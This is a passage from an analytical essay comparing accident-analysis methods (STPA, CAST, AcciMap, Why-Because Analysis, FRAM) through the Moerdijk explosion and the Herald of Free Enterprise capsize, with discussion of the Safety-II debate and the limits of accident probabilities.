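- The unit registers that the aircraft has already stopped. The measured wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment while the unit is correcting a skid, even though the aircraft is still moving fast.
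- The unit registers that the aircraft is still in the air. On a wet runway the wheels may slide over the water without spinning up. A crosswind landing may produce conflicting signals, software that smooths the wheel-speed signal may delay it, or a sensor may fail.

The analysts also consider cases in which the controller gives the right command but it has no effect. The unit may send the brake command, but a wiring fault may block it, the hydraulic pressure may be too low, or someone may have switched the brakes to a backup mode that bypasses the unit. They analyze human controllers in the same way. For example, the crew may see a fault warning but leave the unit on because their procedures don't tell them to switch it off.

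Leveson and Thomas want whole scenarios and warn against bare lists of factors such as "wheel speed sensor failure". They say such a list amounts to an FMEA and can lead an analyst to miss how several factors combine. In the false-stop scenario, the skid correction and the speed measurement both work, but together they lead the unit to register a stop that has not happened. Engineers who know this could require the unit to confirm a stop by some means other than wheel speed, and they could write a test for it. They can trace the new requirement back through the unsafe control action and the hazard to the loss it is meant to prevent.

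### CAST and the explosion at Moerdijk

In a CAST analysis, the investigator draws the control structure as it stood at the time of the loss, establishes what happened physically, and then works up through the structure. At each level, the investigator asks what a controller was responsible for, what it did or failed to do, and why that seemed reasonable given its process model and circumstances. The investigator then examines factors that affect the whole structure, such as communication and gradual change. Leveson leaves blame to the courts. She argues that people who fear blame hide information, and that punishing operators does not remove the reasons for what they did.

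Leveson applied the method to an explosion on 3 June 2014 at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The explosion injured two people and threw debris 800 metres. A Dutch court later fined the company €2.5 million for taking too few precautions, according to NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019). Leveson wrote her analysis for a European Union exercise in 2016 and 2017, and based it on the Dutch Safety Board's official report.

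The board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) reports that Shell had shut down the plant on 25 May to replace the catalyst in two reactors. The catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, came as pellets. To restart the reactors, the operators had to soak the pellets in a liquid called ethylbenzene and warm them. Ethylbenzene and nitrogen had to flow through together to spread the liquid evenly, but there was too little of both, and some pellets stayed dry. In the dry patches, ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and there was not enough liquid to carry off the heat. The patches became so hot that a further reaction began, which released gas.

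At 22:16 a protection system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, because the liquid in a vessel connected to the reactor had risen too high. The system was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, and it worked as designed. But gas from the reactor used the same outlet and could no longer escape. About half an hour later the pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within two minutes. The relief valves could not release gas that quickly, and the reactor exploded.

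Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels gave way, but the behavior of the outlet leaves some doubt. It had already closed once that evening and reopened. Leveson writes in one place that the control system reset it, and in another that someone reopened it by hand. It was not reset after the second closure, and the Dutch Safety Board could not establish why. Leveson recommends examining the software closely. If the system should have reset the outlet and didn't, then something did malfunction, although the design was still flawed because closing one outlet could trap the gas.

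The operators had made matters worse by turning up the heat at about 21:30, because the panel operator thought the reactor was warming too slowly. His screen showed the temperature but not how fast it was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to reveal the hot patches. Alarms had sounded throughout the shift, as he expected from earlier restarts. The alarm for excessive reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the explosion. The control system was set up for normal production and gave him little help. A restart after a catalyst change happens only every three or four years, and neither he nor his team leader had done one before.

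Nobody else at Shell expected the reaction either. In 1977 the company had heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst it then used, and nothing happened. It later switched to another supplier's catalyst, and in 2011 that supplier changed its production process, which left considerably more of certain chromium compounds in the pellets. The supplier did not draw attention to this because the pellets still met the agreed specification, but a careful reader could have deduced it from the safety information sheet. In 2014 Shell treated the new pellets as equivalent to the old ones in its risk screening, without a laboratory test. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, also traces the hot spots to poorly wetted pellets of a catalyst that differed from the one tested in 1977. In STAMP's terms, the test result had become part of everyone's process model, and they received no feedback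 that it was out of date.

Shell had received a warning from a plant of the same design in Nanhai, China. A reactor there had overheated by hundreds of degrees in the same phase of a restart. The operators suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and mainly recommended changes to the hydrogen system. If the investigators had continued to consider ethylbenzene, a laboratory test might have shown whether the operators were right. Leveson lists several reasons why the Nanhai reactor did not explode, including that its operators had soaked the pellets for six hours before heating them and that the outlet to the flare was reopened in time. Because the two incidents differed in several ways, comparing them can't show which difference prevented an explosion.

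Leveson's account also leaves unclear whether the supplier's 2011 change to the catalyst can explain the Nanhai incident, because she dates the incident to 2010 in some places and 2011 in others. If it happened in 2010, the change cannot explain it, and an earlier version of the catalyst may already have been reactive. She nevertheless writes in her 2026 paper that the change had led to similar incidents at other Shell plants.

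Shell had a procedure for checking changes, called management of change, which required a risk assessment, but staff did not apply it to the restart instructions. Operators rewrote these instructions from the previous version for each maintenance stop, and over the years they left out details that seemed inessential. For instance, the designers had set a heating rate of 30°C per hour, but the instructions no longer mentioned it, and the operators agreed with an engineer on 50°C per hour.

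The required nitrogen flow had also disappeared from the instructions. The designers had calculated 475 kilograms per hour, and on the night of the accident the flow was about 240. Shell later calculated that the reactor needed about 1,700. So the operators could have followed the original design and still had less than a third of the nitrogen they needed. Better management of change would have preserved the designers' figure, but someone would have had to test it to find out it was wrong.

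The regulators, at the top of the control structure, mainly checked whether a company had a proper safety management system and followed it. Of the 72 companies in the province that came under the rules on major accidents, Shell Moerdijk ranked highest for risk, but its good management score reduced the number of inspections. In 2011 inspectors rated its identification of hazards only "moderate" and did not follow this up. The regulators' good opinion of Shell therefore led them to collect less of the feedback that might have corrected that opinion.

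Leveson could not interview anyone, so she listed what she did not know in a column headed "Questions Raised", beside her explanations. One question was why inexperienced operators ran the restart when Shell's own safety report called for experienced ones. Perhaps nobody else was available, or perhaps the manager didn't know about the requirement. The remedy would be more trained staff in the first case and better communication in the second. Writing down such questions is one of CAST's strengths, because it makes investigators less likely to present a guess as a finding.

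She was less cautious about the control structure, much of which she had to assume. She says that it "almost surely does not match the structure within Shell", but thinks this hardly matters because someone ought to have had each responsibility. That is reasonable for deciding which controls a plant needs, but less convincing as an explanation of this accident, because a manager neglecting a duty is a different cause from a company never assigning it.

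### What happens to the analyst's doubts?

An engineer who suspects that tired maintenance crews make leaks more likely can include this in an STPA without knowing how often it happens. She needs a coherent account of how a tired fitter could leave a valve in the wrong position and how that could lead to a hazard. In a PRA she would have to supply a number, and without one she might leave the suspicion out.

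But the list doesn't show how well supported each scenario is. Leveson and Thomas list several reasons why the brake control unit might not register a landing, including a wet runway, a crosswind, a delayed signal and a broken sensor. Two of these closely resemble real accidents described elsewhere in their handbook, which involved thrust reversers, the devices that redirect an engine's thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. On one very wet runway, the wheels slid over the water, and the software did not register the landing and kept the reversers locked. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind and the reversers stayed locked there too. The pilots, who expected them to work as usual, applied engine power and accelerated into an embankment. The brake scenarios don't indicate that the wet runway and the crosswind have such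 precedents, or whether anyone has ever seen the delayed signal cause trouble.

The process model represents what the controller knows. An analyst can use it to describe a brake unit that registers a landing too late, but not to record their own doubt about whether the signal could be delayed long enough to matter. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down their assumptions and reasoning, and they mark one half-explained scenario with a note that it needs finishing. Analysts could record their doubts in the same way, but the handbook has no scale for the strength of evidence and no rule for handling weak evidence.

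The omission is deliberate. The purpose of STPA is to find behaviour that engineers should design out, and for that purpose they do not need to rank scenarios by likelihood. Leveson and Thomas call it "a worst-case analysis method". Analysts may not drop an unsafe control action on the grounds that the pilots would probably recover, or that a backup exists. They may set priorities by the seriousness of the loss. Leveson also wants the analysis to begin before there is a detailed design, when nobody could calculate a meaningful frequency. Her further reason is that people are bad at judging unusual events. She reports that teams on real projects have often dismissed reasonable scenarios as marginal or extremely unlikely. (Her own definition of risk replaces likelihood with the strength of the controls.)

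The Moerdijk accident supports Leveson on this point. Shell's safety analysts knew that an ethylbenzene explosion would have huge consequences, but they left it out of their quantitative risk analysis because they considered it highly unlikely. It was not among the ten accident scenarios that the law required the company to work out for each plant. Once the analysts had dismissed the explosion, nobody had a reason to test the catalyst, which could have corrected their judgement.

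STPA might have prevented the explosion at Moerdijk, even though it probably would not have revealed the chemistry. An analyst who asked when it would be unsafe to close the outlet to the flare could have answered "when gas is building up in the reactor" without knowing where the gas might come from. The reaction would have been harder to find. A control structure shows who controls what, and Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how a fire spreads. Engineers and managers at the plant could not imagine an ethylbenzene explosion, and an STPA team would have relied on the same people for its knowledge of the chemistry. Leveson and Thomas therefore overstate STPA's coverage when they say that including software and operators ensures that an analysis covers all potential causes.

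Leaving out likelihood does little harm when a remedy is cheap. If a few lines of software would keep the brake unit from registering a skid as a stop, the engineers can add them without knowing how often that happens. An expensive remedy is harder to justify when the scenario it prevents may never occur, especially if the same money could address a scenario with better evidence behind it.

Engineers face a harder decision when preventing one hazard makes another more likely. For example, aircraft software locks the thrust reversers until it detects a landing, because they are dangerous in flight. If engineers make the lock easier to release, the reversers are more likely to work on a wet runway, but also more likely to deploy in the air. People can die either way, so a worst-case analysis cannot determine how strict the lock should be. Leveson would first look for a design that avoids the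 conflict, such as a more reliable way to detect a landing. If there isn't one, the engineers have to estimate how often each kind of error would occur, which STPA does not do.

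## What counts as a cause in AcciMap, FRAM and Why-Because Analysis?

CAST traces an accident to inadequate control. AcciMap, FRAM and Why-Because Analysis start from different ideas of a cause. Rasmussen's ferry example, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, is useful for comparing them. On 6 March 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. As it gathered speed, the bow wave flooded the car deck and the ship rolled onto its side, killing 193 people.

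The official inquiry found that the assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had to make sure that the doors were shut, but his orders also required him to be on the bridge before departure. He left the car deck because he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming. The captain could not see the doors and had no light to show their position, so he assumed they were shut unless someone told him otherwise. The bow was also lower in the water than usual. The crew had filled tanks there with water so that the ramp at Zeebrugge could reach the upper car deck, and they had not finished pumping them out.

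### AcciMap

Rasmussen's AcciMap is a six-level chart of a single accident. From top to bottom, the levels are government; regulators and industry associations; company management; the managers who run daily operations; people's actions and physical events; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst writes each contributing factor in a box at the level where the decision or event occurred, then draws an arrow from it to whatever it contributed to. For the ferry, the company's refusal to fit indicator lights, which some of its captains had asked for, goes at the company management level, and an arrow runs from it to the captain's decision to sail, further down.

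Kate Branford later proposed a simpler layout with four layers: the outside world, the organisation, physical events and people's actions, and the outcomes. *TRAM* (Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2026) adapts this layout for telephone and data networks. Its first case is a company in Western Europe that lost its entire service when attackers flooded its network with traffic.

In their current procedure, experts from the company build the chart together in workshops. They start with only the technical events, because leaving people out of the chart at first keeps the group from arguing about blame. Then they add the outcomes and the other factors, including safeguards that didn't work, and sort the factors into layers. They check the whole chart for missing factors and faulty links. Finally, they ask how the company could prevent each factor, control it or make up for its effects.

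The attack exposed two gaps in the method. AcciMap had no separate place for software and data, so Wienen and colleagues added a layer for them. It also could not show a vicious circle, because its arrows lead only from causes to effects. Networks are prone to such circles. For example, phones that lose their connection try to reconnect, and the extra traffic can overload the network further. The revised method allows arrows to form a loop and marks the point where someone broke it. In a later accident, the company broke the loop by blocking every phone from the network.

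To add an arrow to these charts, the experts in the room only have to agree on it. They may have computer logs showing that a switch failed and only an opinion about whether a budget cut mattered, but they draw the same kind of arrow for both. This matters because the charts lead to so many recommendations. The first two cases yielded 136 and 63, and Wienen and colleagues then began sorting recommendations by "maturity", a five-level scale that runs from improvised work to procedures the company regularly reviews. The scale gives the company an order to work in, but it doesn't separate recommendations based on firm evidence from those based on a guess.

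Some analysts set a stricter standard for an arrow. One is Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote about an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant. According to *Definitions and Terminology*, a textbook chapter from Peter Ladkin's research group, Hopkins draws an arrow from A to B only if B would not have happened without A. Ladkin, a computer scientist in Bielefeld, based a method on the same condition.

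### Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin's method, Why-Because Analysis, tests one link at a time. The investigator takes two things that happened, A and B, and asks whether B would still have happened if A had not and everything else had stayed the same. If B would not have happened, A is a "necessary causal factor" of B. If B would or could still have happened, A is not a factor. Another chapter from the group, *What is System Safety?*, credits this counterfactual test to the philosopher David Lewis, who traced the idea back to David Hume.

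Here is the test applied to the ferry:

| Suppose that | What would have followed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bow doors had been shut | The car deck would have stayed dry | The open doors are a factor in the capsize |
| The ferry had kept to a low speed | The bow wave would have stayed below the doorway | The speed is a factor in the capsize |
| The assistant bosun had been at his post | He would have shut the doors | His absence is a factor in the open doors |
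| The bridge had had a warning light | The captain would have seen it and waited | The missing light is a factor in the departure |
| The crew had not been in a hurry | The chief officer could still have left the car deck | The hurry is not a factor |

The investigator then joins the factors with arrows, which form a network because most events depend on several others. Together, the factors behind each event must also be sufficient for it, and this second condition helps to reveal gaps. In 1983 a sister ship had left Dover with its doors open, also because the assistant bosun was asleep, and had come to no harm. Open doors were therefore not enough to capsize a ferry, so an investigator who had listed nothing else would know that something was missing. The check does not identify the missing factor, which in this case was probably the speed, perhaps together with the low bow.

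The last row of the table shows a weakness of the test, which excludes factors that only make an event more likely. Rasmussen thought that pressures such as hurry moved work towards the boundary of safety. But pressure rarely makes a mistake certain, and people make the same mistakes without it, so B usually "could have" happened anyway. The test would therefore exclude hurry even if it doubled the chance that the chief officer would leave. For events that involve chance, Lewis counted A as a cause if B would have been much less likely without it. Hurry could then count as a cause, but someone would have to estimate how much difference it made, and a single accident provides little basis for that.

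"Could have" also covers both outcomes that really were a matter of chance and questions the investigator doesn't know enough to answer. The low bow is an example of the second, because with more information about the bow wave, an engineer might be able to say whether a level ship would have flooded at that speed. The test excludes the factor in both situations, and the finished chart doesn't show whether an absent factor was ruled out or left undecided.

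*What is System Safety?* presents the counterfactual test as the solution to fault trees' lack of a criterion for checking whether a proposed link is causal. The test forces investigators to justify each arrow, and it seems easy to learn, but the answers are only as good as their knowledge of how the system behaves. At Moerdijk, the restart instructions omitted the designers' figure for the nitrogen flow. That figure was far too low, so the reactor could have exploded even if the instructions had kept it, and by Ladkin's rule the omission was not a factor. An investigator who didn't know the figure was too low might well have concluded that keeping it would have prevented the explosion.

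### When two causes are each enough

The counterfactual test gives the wrong answer when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose, contrary to fact, that the motor that closed the ferry's doors had also been broken. If the assistant bosun had been at his post, the doors would still have stayed open because of the motor. If the motor had worked, they would still have stayed open because he was asleep. The test therefore counts neither as a cause, although the doors would have been shut if neither had happened. A company that accepted this result would fix neither problem, and one that repaired only the motor would still depend on one man being awake to close the doors.

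Ladkin's second condition gives some protection because, once both factors are removed, nothing left on the chart is sufficient to explain the open doors, and the investigator knows to look again. The simplest fix is to treat the two as one factor, "the man was asleep or the motor was broken", which passes the test.

The philosopher John Mackie proposed a different test in 1965. He defined a cause as a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect, even if another set would have been sufficient too. The legal scholar Richard Wright later developed a similar test for court cases. For the ferry, one such set is that the man was asleep and nobody else was going to shut the doors. The rest of the set isn't sufficient without his sleep, so his sleep counts as a cause. The broken motor counts by the same reasoning.

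The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the "what if" question but allow the investigator to change other facts before asking it. The investigator first supposes that the motor worked, then asks whether the man's absence would have made a difference. It would have, so his absence was a cause. It is hard to decide which facts the investigator may change, since with enough freedom almost anything would count as a cause. For instance, if the investigator may suppose that every ferry has a spare crewman who needs the chief officer's permission to act, the chief officer's silence becomes a cause as well.

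These repairs correct the test's wrong answers when the investigator knows the facts, but they don't help in the more common case where nobody knows what would have happened.

Some researchers reject the counterfactual test for accidents that involve organisations. The sociologist Scott Snook did so in his study of how American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. *Definitions and Terminology* reports that Ladkin and Jörn Stuphorn responded by redrawing Snook's explanation, including its psychological and sociological theories, as a Why-Because graph. The notation can therefore represent organisational causes, but whether each one passes the counterfactual test depends on how confident one can be about what people would have done if the organisation had been different.

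### FRAM

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) begins with how a job normally gets done. The analyst divides the job into functions, which are things that people, machines or organisations have to do, and describes each by six aspects. For the function "shut the bow doors", these might be:

- **Input**, which starts the function: the last vehicle is on board.
- **Output**, which is the result: the doors are shut.
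- **Precondition**, which must hold first: the ramp is clear of the doors.
- **Resource**, which the function needs or uses up: a crewman and power for the motor.
- **Control**, which guides the function: the ship's standing orders.
- **Time**, which limits when it happens: before the ship leaves the berth.

The output of one function is often an aspect of another. For example, shut doors are a precondition for leaving the berth. After tracing these connections, the analyst asks how each output varies in practice. It may come late or not at all, or be less exact than the next function requires. The analyst then considers whether a variation in one function would make the next one vary more or less, and looks for ways to keep the variations from building up.

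FRAM rests on four principles, which Leveson quotes from Hollnagel to criticise them. The first is that successes and failures happen in much the same way. The second is that people constantly make approximate adjustments to their work because time, information and materials are short. The third is that the variation in a single function is rarely large enough to cause an accident, but several variations can combine with unexpected results. The fourth, which Hollnagel calls "functional resonance", is that variations can reinforce one another until their effect is disproportionately large. He took the term "resonance" from physics, where small pushes in time with a swing's motion send it high.

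The *Herald* has been the subject of a FRAM study too. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau (2022), in *A Review of the Application of FRAM and STAMP Approaches*, list it among 33 studies that combine FRAM with another technique. Its authors, Zheng and Tian, rewrote the FRAM description in a form that a model checker could examine. (A model checker is a program that searches the possible states of a system for any that break a given rule.)

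A simple FRAM account of the ferry would stress how ordinary most of the behaviour was. The chief officer went to the bridge so that the ship could leave on time. The captain took silence to mean that all was well. The crew didn't wait for the tanks to empty. Each adjustment saved time and usually did no harm, and they became deadly only in combination. The 1983 sailing supports this reading, since the most alarming deviation had already happened once without an accident.

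But sleeping through the call to stations is hardly an adjustment to the demands of the work. A counterfactual test could also pick out several of the facts in the FRAM account. The main difference is that a FRAM analyst looks at habits that were present on every voyage, which an investigator searching for a fault might pass over because they were normal.

Leveson objects that functional resonance cannot be a general theory of accidents, because some causes, such as corrosion that weakens a tank or a driver's daydream, are not approximate adjustments. She also argues that resonance still leads to a sequence of events, despite Hollnagel's claim to replace "linear" causes. He describes some outcomes as "noncausal", and she replies that the variation in people's work, which he describes, is their cause. These criticisms are fair, because a sudden or disproportionate effect still has causes,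 and calling it unpredictable describes the analyst's knowledge.

In another objection, Leveson wrote in 2020 that she had never seen a way to analyse a FRAM description, though she allowed that one might exist. But Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau list five studies from 2015 to 2017 that used model checkers to do this. Leveson's related point about size still applies to large systems. Her own team's description of an aircraft collision-avoidance system had at least 10⁴⁰ possible states.

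Basic FRAM does not record how strong a connection is or how good the evidence for it is. Researchers have tried to add numbers, for instance by simulating random variation in air traffic management or by applying fuzzy logic, which calculates with vague categories such as "rather late", to aircraft de-icing. One study of a railway accident needed the historical frequency of every risk factor. Mofidi Naeini and Nadeau note that most of these combinations of FRAM with other methods have been tried only in the setting they were designed for.

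### Hindsight, stopping points and what the method looks for

All these methods, like CAST, are vulnerable to hindsight bias because the investigator already knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias by giving people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and telling different groups that it had ended in different ways. He then asked how likely each ending had been, given the description. People rated the ending they had been told as more likely than people who had not been told it, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

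Leveson describes a hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery, and the patient came to harm. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had never done any harm. This operation was of a new type that required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor was unsure who was responsible for giving it, the electronic record didn't specify this, and everyone involved thought that someone else was doing it. Without these facts, an investigator could easily conclude that the nurse was careless. Nobody investigated with Leveson's methods until a third such event.

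Asking why each action seemed reasonable at the time, as CAST does, makes investigators fairer to the nurse, but hindsight still affects what they choose to study. They examine how she handled this drug because of what happened next, and ignore many other things she left undone that day.

Investigators also have to decide where to stop tracing causes. One could explain the *Herald* accident by the sleeping crewman, by the company's refusal to fit lights, or by the competition that made the company hurry. Each answer suggests a different remedy. *Definitions and Terminology* defines a "root cause" as a factor on the chart with no further causes shown, so the root causes depend on where the investigator stopped. Ladkin's group asks investigators to state their rules for when to stop and which facts to consider. Different rules produce different charts of the same accident, and no single chart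 is the correct one.

The choice of facts matters as much as the stopping point. In the group's published example, an Airbus A320 overran a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993 and struck an earth bank. Both the bank and the late braking pass the counterfactual test for the collision, but an investigator who considers only the aircraft and its crew will never ask whether the bank should have been there.

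The method influences which facts seem relevant. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, who studied Swedish manuals for accident investigators in 2009, called this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". The telephone company's chart, for example, obscured an essential part of the network until Wienen and colleagues added a layer for software and data. Similarly, an analyst using STAMP will tend to find poor control, while one using FRAM will tend to find variation. These findings need not contradict each other, but one method may reveal a flaw that another misses. Whether two analysts using the same method reach the same findings is a separate question.

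### Safety-II and Safety-III

In his books of 2014 and 2018, Hollnagel draws on the problems of accident investigation to criticize the traditional approach to safety as a whole, which he calls Safety-I. This approach aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. In his view, it reacts to accidents, looks for the failures behind them and treats people mainly as a source of error. He proposes Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right. He argues that work usually succeeds because people adjust what they do, so investigators need to understand ordinary work before they can explain why it sometimes fails.

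Studying ordinary work is appealing partly because there is so much more of it. If one departure in 10,000 ends in an accident, someone who studies only accidents ignores the other 9,999. Studying those departures also helps address Perrow's complaint that investigators look only at systems that failed. If captains on every ferry took silence to mean that the doors were shut, the habit would still be a necessary factor in the *Herald*'s capsize, but it would not explain why that ferry capsized and the others didn't.

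Leveson attacked this programme in a long paper in 2020 and restated her case in January 2026. She calls her alternative Safety-III for convenience, to set it beside Hollnagel's approach, and says that much of it dates from the 1950s. It is system safety engineering extended by STAMP, and its purpose is to design hazards out of the whole system before anyone is hurt.

Leveson's first complaint is that Safety-I is a straw man. Engineers have tried to prevent accidents in advance for at least a century, she says, and hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, partly supports her. He points out that Hollnagel invented the label "Safety I" and that hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses it, so the debate had only one party. But Hollnagel's description has some basis. Leveson's own table of the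 field describes standard safety engineering as explaining accidents by "linear chains of failure events" and looking for a root cause, which is close to what Hollnagel says about Safety-I. She has spent much of her career criticising that approach too.

She also finds "going right" too vague to be a goal. A hospital that cuts staff can become more profitable but less safe, so more success of one kind need not mean fewer accidents. If "going right" just means that no accident happens, then Safety-II has the same goal as everyone else. Haavik reports a similar criticism from other researchers, that Safety-II becomes Safety-I again as soon as someone defines success, but he doesn't take a side.

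Hollnagel claims that success and failure happen "in the same way". Leveson replies that if a driver brakes in time on Monday and not on Tuesday, something must have been different on Tuesday, and the investigator's job is to find it. She is right about any particular accident. Hollnagel's claim is more plausible about kinds of behaviour, since the same habit of relying on a colleague can save time on one voyage and contribute to a disaster on another. The two claims are compatible, and Leveson allows that he may mean something of this sort.

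Her most serious objection is that people learn the wrong lessons from success. Hospitals used the Therac-25 hundreds of times before it first gave a massive overdose. Each time someone skips a step and nothing bad happens, the shortcut looks safer, although the risk is the same as before. She adds that even a good safety record can mislead. When some organisations rewarded the groups with the fewest incidents, people reported fewer incidents, and serious accidents went up. She thinks failures and controlled experiments teach much more than uneventful days.

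However, this objection is to treating a good outcome as proof of safety, and one can study ordinary work without doing that. Someone watching the *Herald*'s crew prepare to leave on a normal day could have noticed that the captain had no way to know whether the doors were shut. To notice this, the observer would have to ask what could go wrong, even if the departure went smoothly.

The dispute is also about who should keep a system safe. Surfing Complexity (2024), a software engineering blog, summarises Leveson's position as the view that the design should ensure safety, so accidents result from design errors. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, recasts Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II as one between managing safety through "centralized control" and managing it through "guided adaptability", in which an organisation helps people adapt safely.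 This version fits the dispute better than Hollnagel's own. Under it, Safety-I need not be merely reactive, and much of Leveson's work belongs to Safety-I because STAMP is a theory of control.

Leveson would say that she leaves room for adaptation. She wants people to be able to handle the unexpected, but insists that the design has to make this possible by giving them accurate information in time. If every engine on an aircraft fails, the pilot may understand the problem perfectly and still be unable to save the aircraft. She says Hollnagel's statement that people can detect and correct problems is true only when the design allows them to, and that telling nurses to be resilient will not create those conditions.

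Hollnagel's supporters have mostly answered by describing his contribution differently. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, say that he left patient safety with a new way of seeing the subject rather than "a fixed doctrine". This description makes Leveson's corroded tank less damaging, because a way of seeing need not explain every accident, but it also gives up the claim that made functional resonance interesting as a theory of causes. Hollnagel himself has not retreated. His *From Safety to Safely* (2026) still presents Safety-I as the conventional view and argues for managing an organisation's capacity to perform well.

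Others see no need to choose between Safety-I and Safety-II. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls them complementary. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that poor practice in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss its original ideas. Even Hollnagel's 2014 book ends by recommending that organisations keep the existing methods and add his, which Leveson finds exasperating after 200 pages of criticism. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, objects that the literature on all three approaches contains little about risk. Analysts cannot determine how much confidence a suspected cause deserves just by counting successes or listing hazards.

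The Moerdijk explosion partly supports both sides. Leveson doubts that investigators should spend time on how things usually go right, because "We know that before the accident occurred." Shell did not know it, although anyone who had studied its earlier, uneventful restarts could have seen details disappearing from the instructions. But those uneventful restarts were also part of the reason nobody worried. To see that the missing details mattered, an observer would have needed to know what the designers had wanted those details to prevent, which a hazard analysis is meant to record.

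## Why does Leveson reject accident probabilities, and does the evidence support her?

STPA leaves out likelihood because Leveson thinks nobody can estimate it well enough for the result to be useful. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires contractors to judge how severe and how likely each hazard is. Leveson (2024), in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, calls that kind of risk assessment "impossible". Some practitioners agree. Miller (2018), who had studied the problem for twenty years as a safety consultant, argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* that all risk prediction distorts people's understanding and takes effort away from well-reasoned arguments about safety.

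Leveson's case against accident probabilities combines claims about old data, design errors, failures that share a cause, human behaviour and human judgement. Some of these claims are much stronger than others, and one that holds for software may not hold for a pipe.

### Old data and new designs

An analyst who needs a failure rate for a valve usually takes it from records of similar valves. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, objects that engineers usually build a new system because the existing ones are no longer good enough, so the records describe something different. Even if the design stays the same, its use and surroundings change. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she adds that a historical failure rate reflects how well people designed and managed the old plants. Unless the analyst describes those conditions, nobody can check whether they still apply.

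This is a good reason to be careful with old data, but not to discard it. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, a defence of PRA, the Stanford engineer Paté-Cornell (2025) recommends using "surrogate" data from similar equipment when a new system has no record. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, drew on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. Such data are less reliable the more the new system differs from the old one, and the difference may be hard to see. Shell's 1977 test of ethylbenzene seemed to apply to the catalyst at Moerdijk in 2014 but did not.

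### Errors in the design

A backup valve protects against wear because two valves seldom wear out on the same day, but it doesn't protect against a design error, which every copy has from the start. Leveson points out that software is nothing but design, so a second computer running the same program will have the same error. She also says that almost all accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements, which careful programming does not correct.

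*Engineering a Safer World* describes an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup valve, which the operator was supposed to open if the first one stuck. When the operator commanded the first valve to open, two indicator lights came on, but they showed only that power had reached the valve, which was still shut. The operator therefore left the backup closed, and there was an explosion. An extensive PRA had correctly found that the two valves were unlikely to fail together, but it had ignored the possibility of a wiring error. Leveson argues that nobody could have given that error a probability, and that anyone who had noticed it should have corrected it instead.

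She is right about the wiring, but it doesn't follow that failures caused by design errors have no frequency. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that the same probabilistic measures suit both design faults and hardware failures. One reason is that a software failure often depends on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the computer are doing. In some of the Therac-25 accidents, for example, the software gave an overdose because an operator had corrected the settings very quickly. Nobody could predict at which treatment that would happen, but someone could still have counted overdoses per thousand treatments. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, mocks the idea that software is deterministic and therefore beyond the reach of probability.

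The practical difficulty is collecting enough data. If a program fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. So 500 safe treatments would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that overdoses happen less than about once in 170 treatments. To show that they happen less than once in a million, the manufacturer would need about three million safe treatments. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a change to the software could make the earlier results worthless. Software failures therefore do have probabilities, but for the very low rates that safety requires, engineers often can't measure them before the system goes into service.

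### Failures that share a cause

Suppose that two cooling pumps back each other up, and each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, then

both pumps fail = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood or a mistake that one fitter made on each of them. Then

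both pumps fail = (0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000 demands. The shared cause makes the double failure about a hundred times as frequent, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before.

An analyst who had overlooked the shared cause would not find it by putting a range on the failure rate. Suppose she replaces the rate of 1 in 1,000 with a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300. If she still assumes independence, the chance that both pumps fail ranges from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 90,000. The true figure is nine times the top of that range. In *Treatment of Uncertainty in Risk Based Regulations and Standards for Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2000) quotes a similar warning from the risk analyst Parry that a distribution produced this way still depends on the assumptions and approximations the analyst chose.

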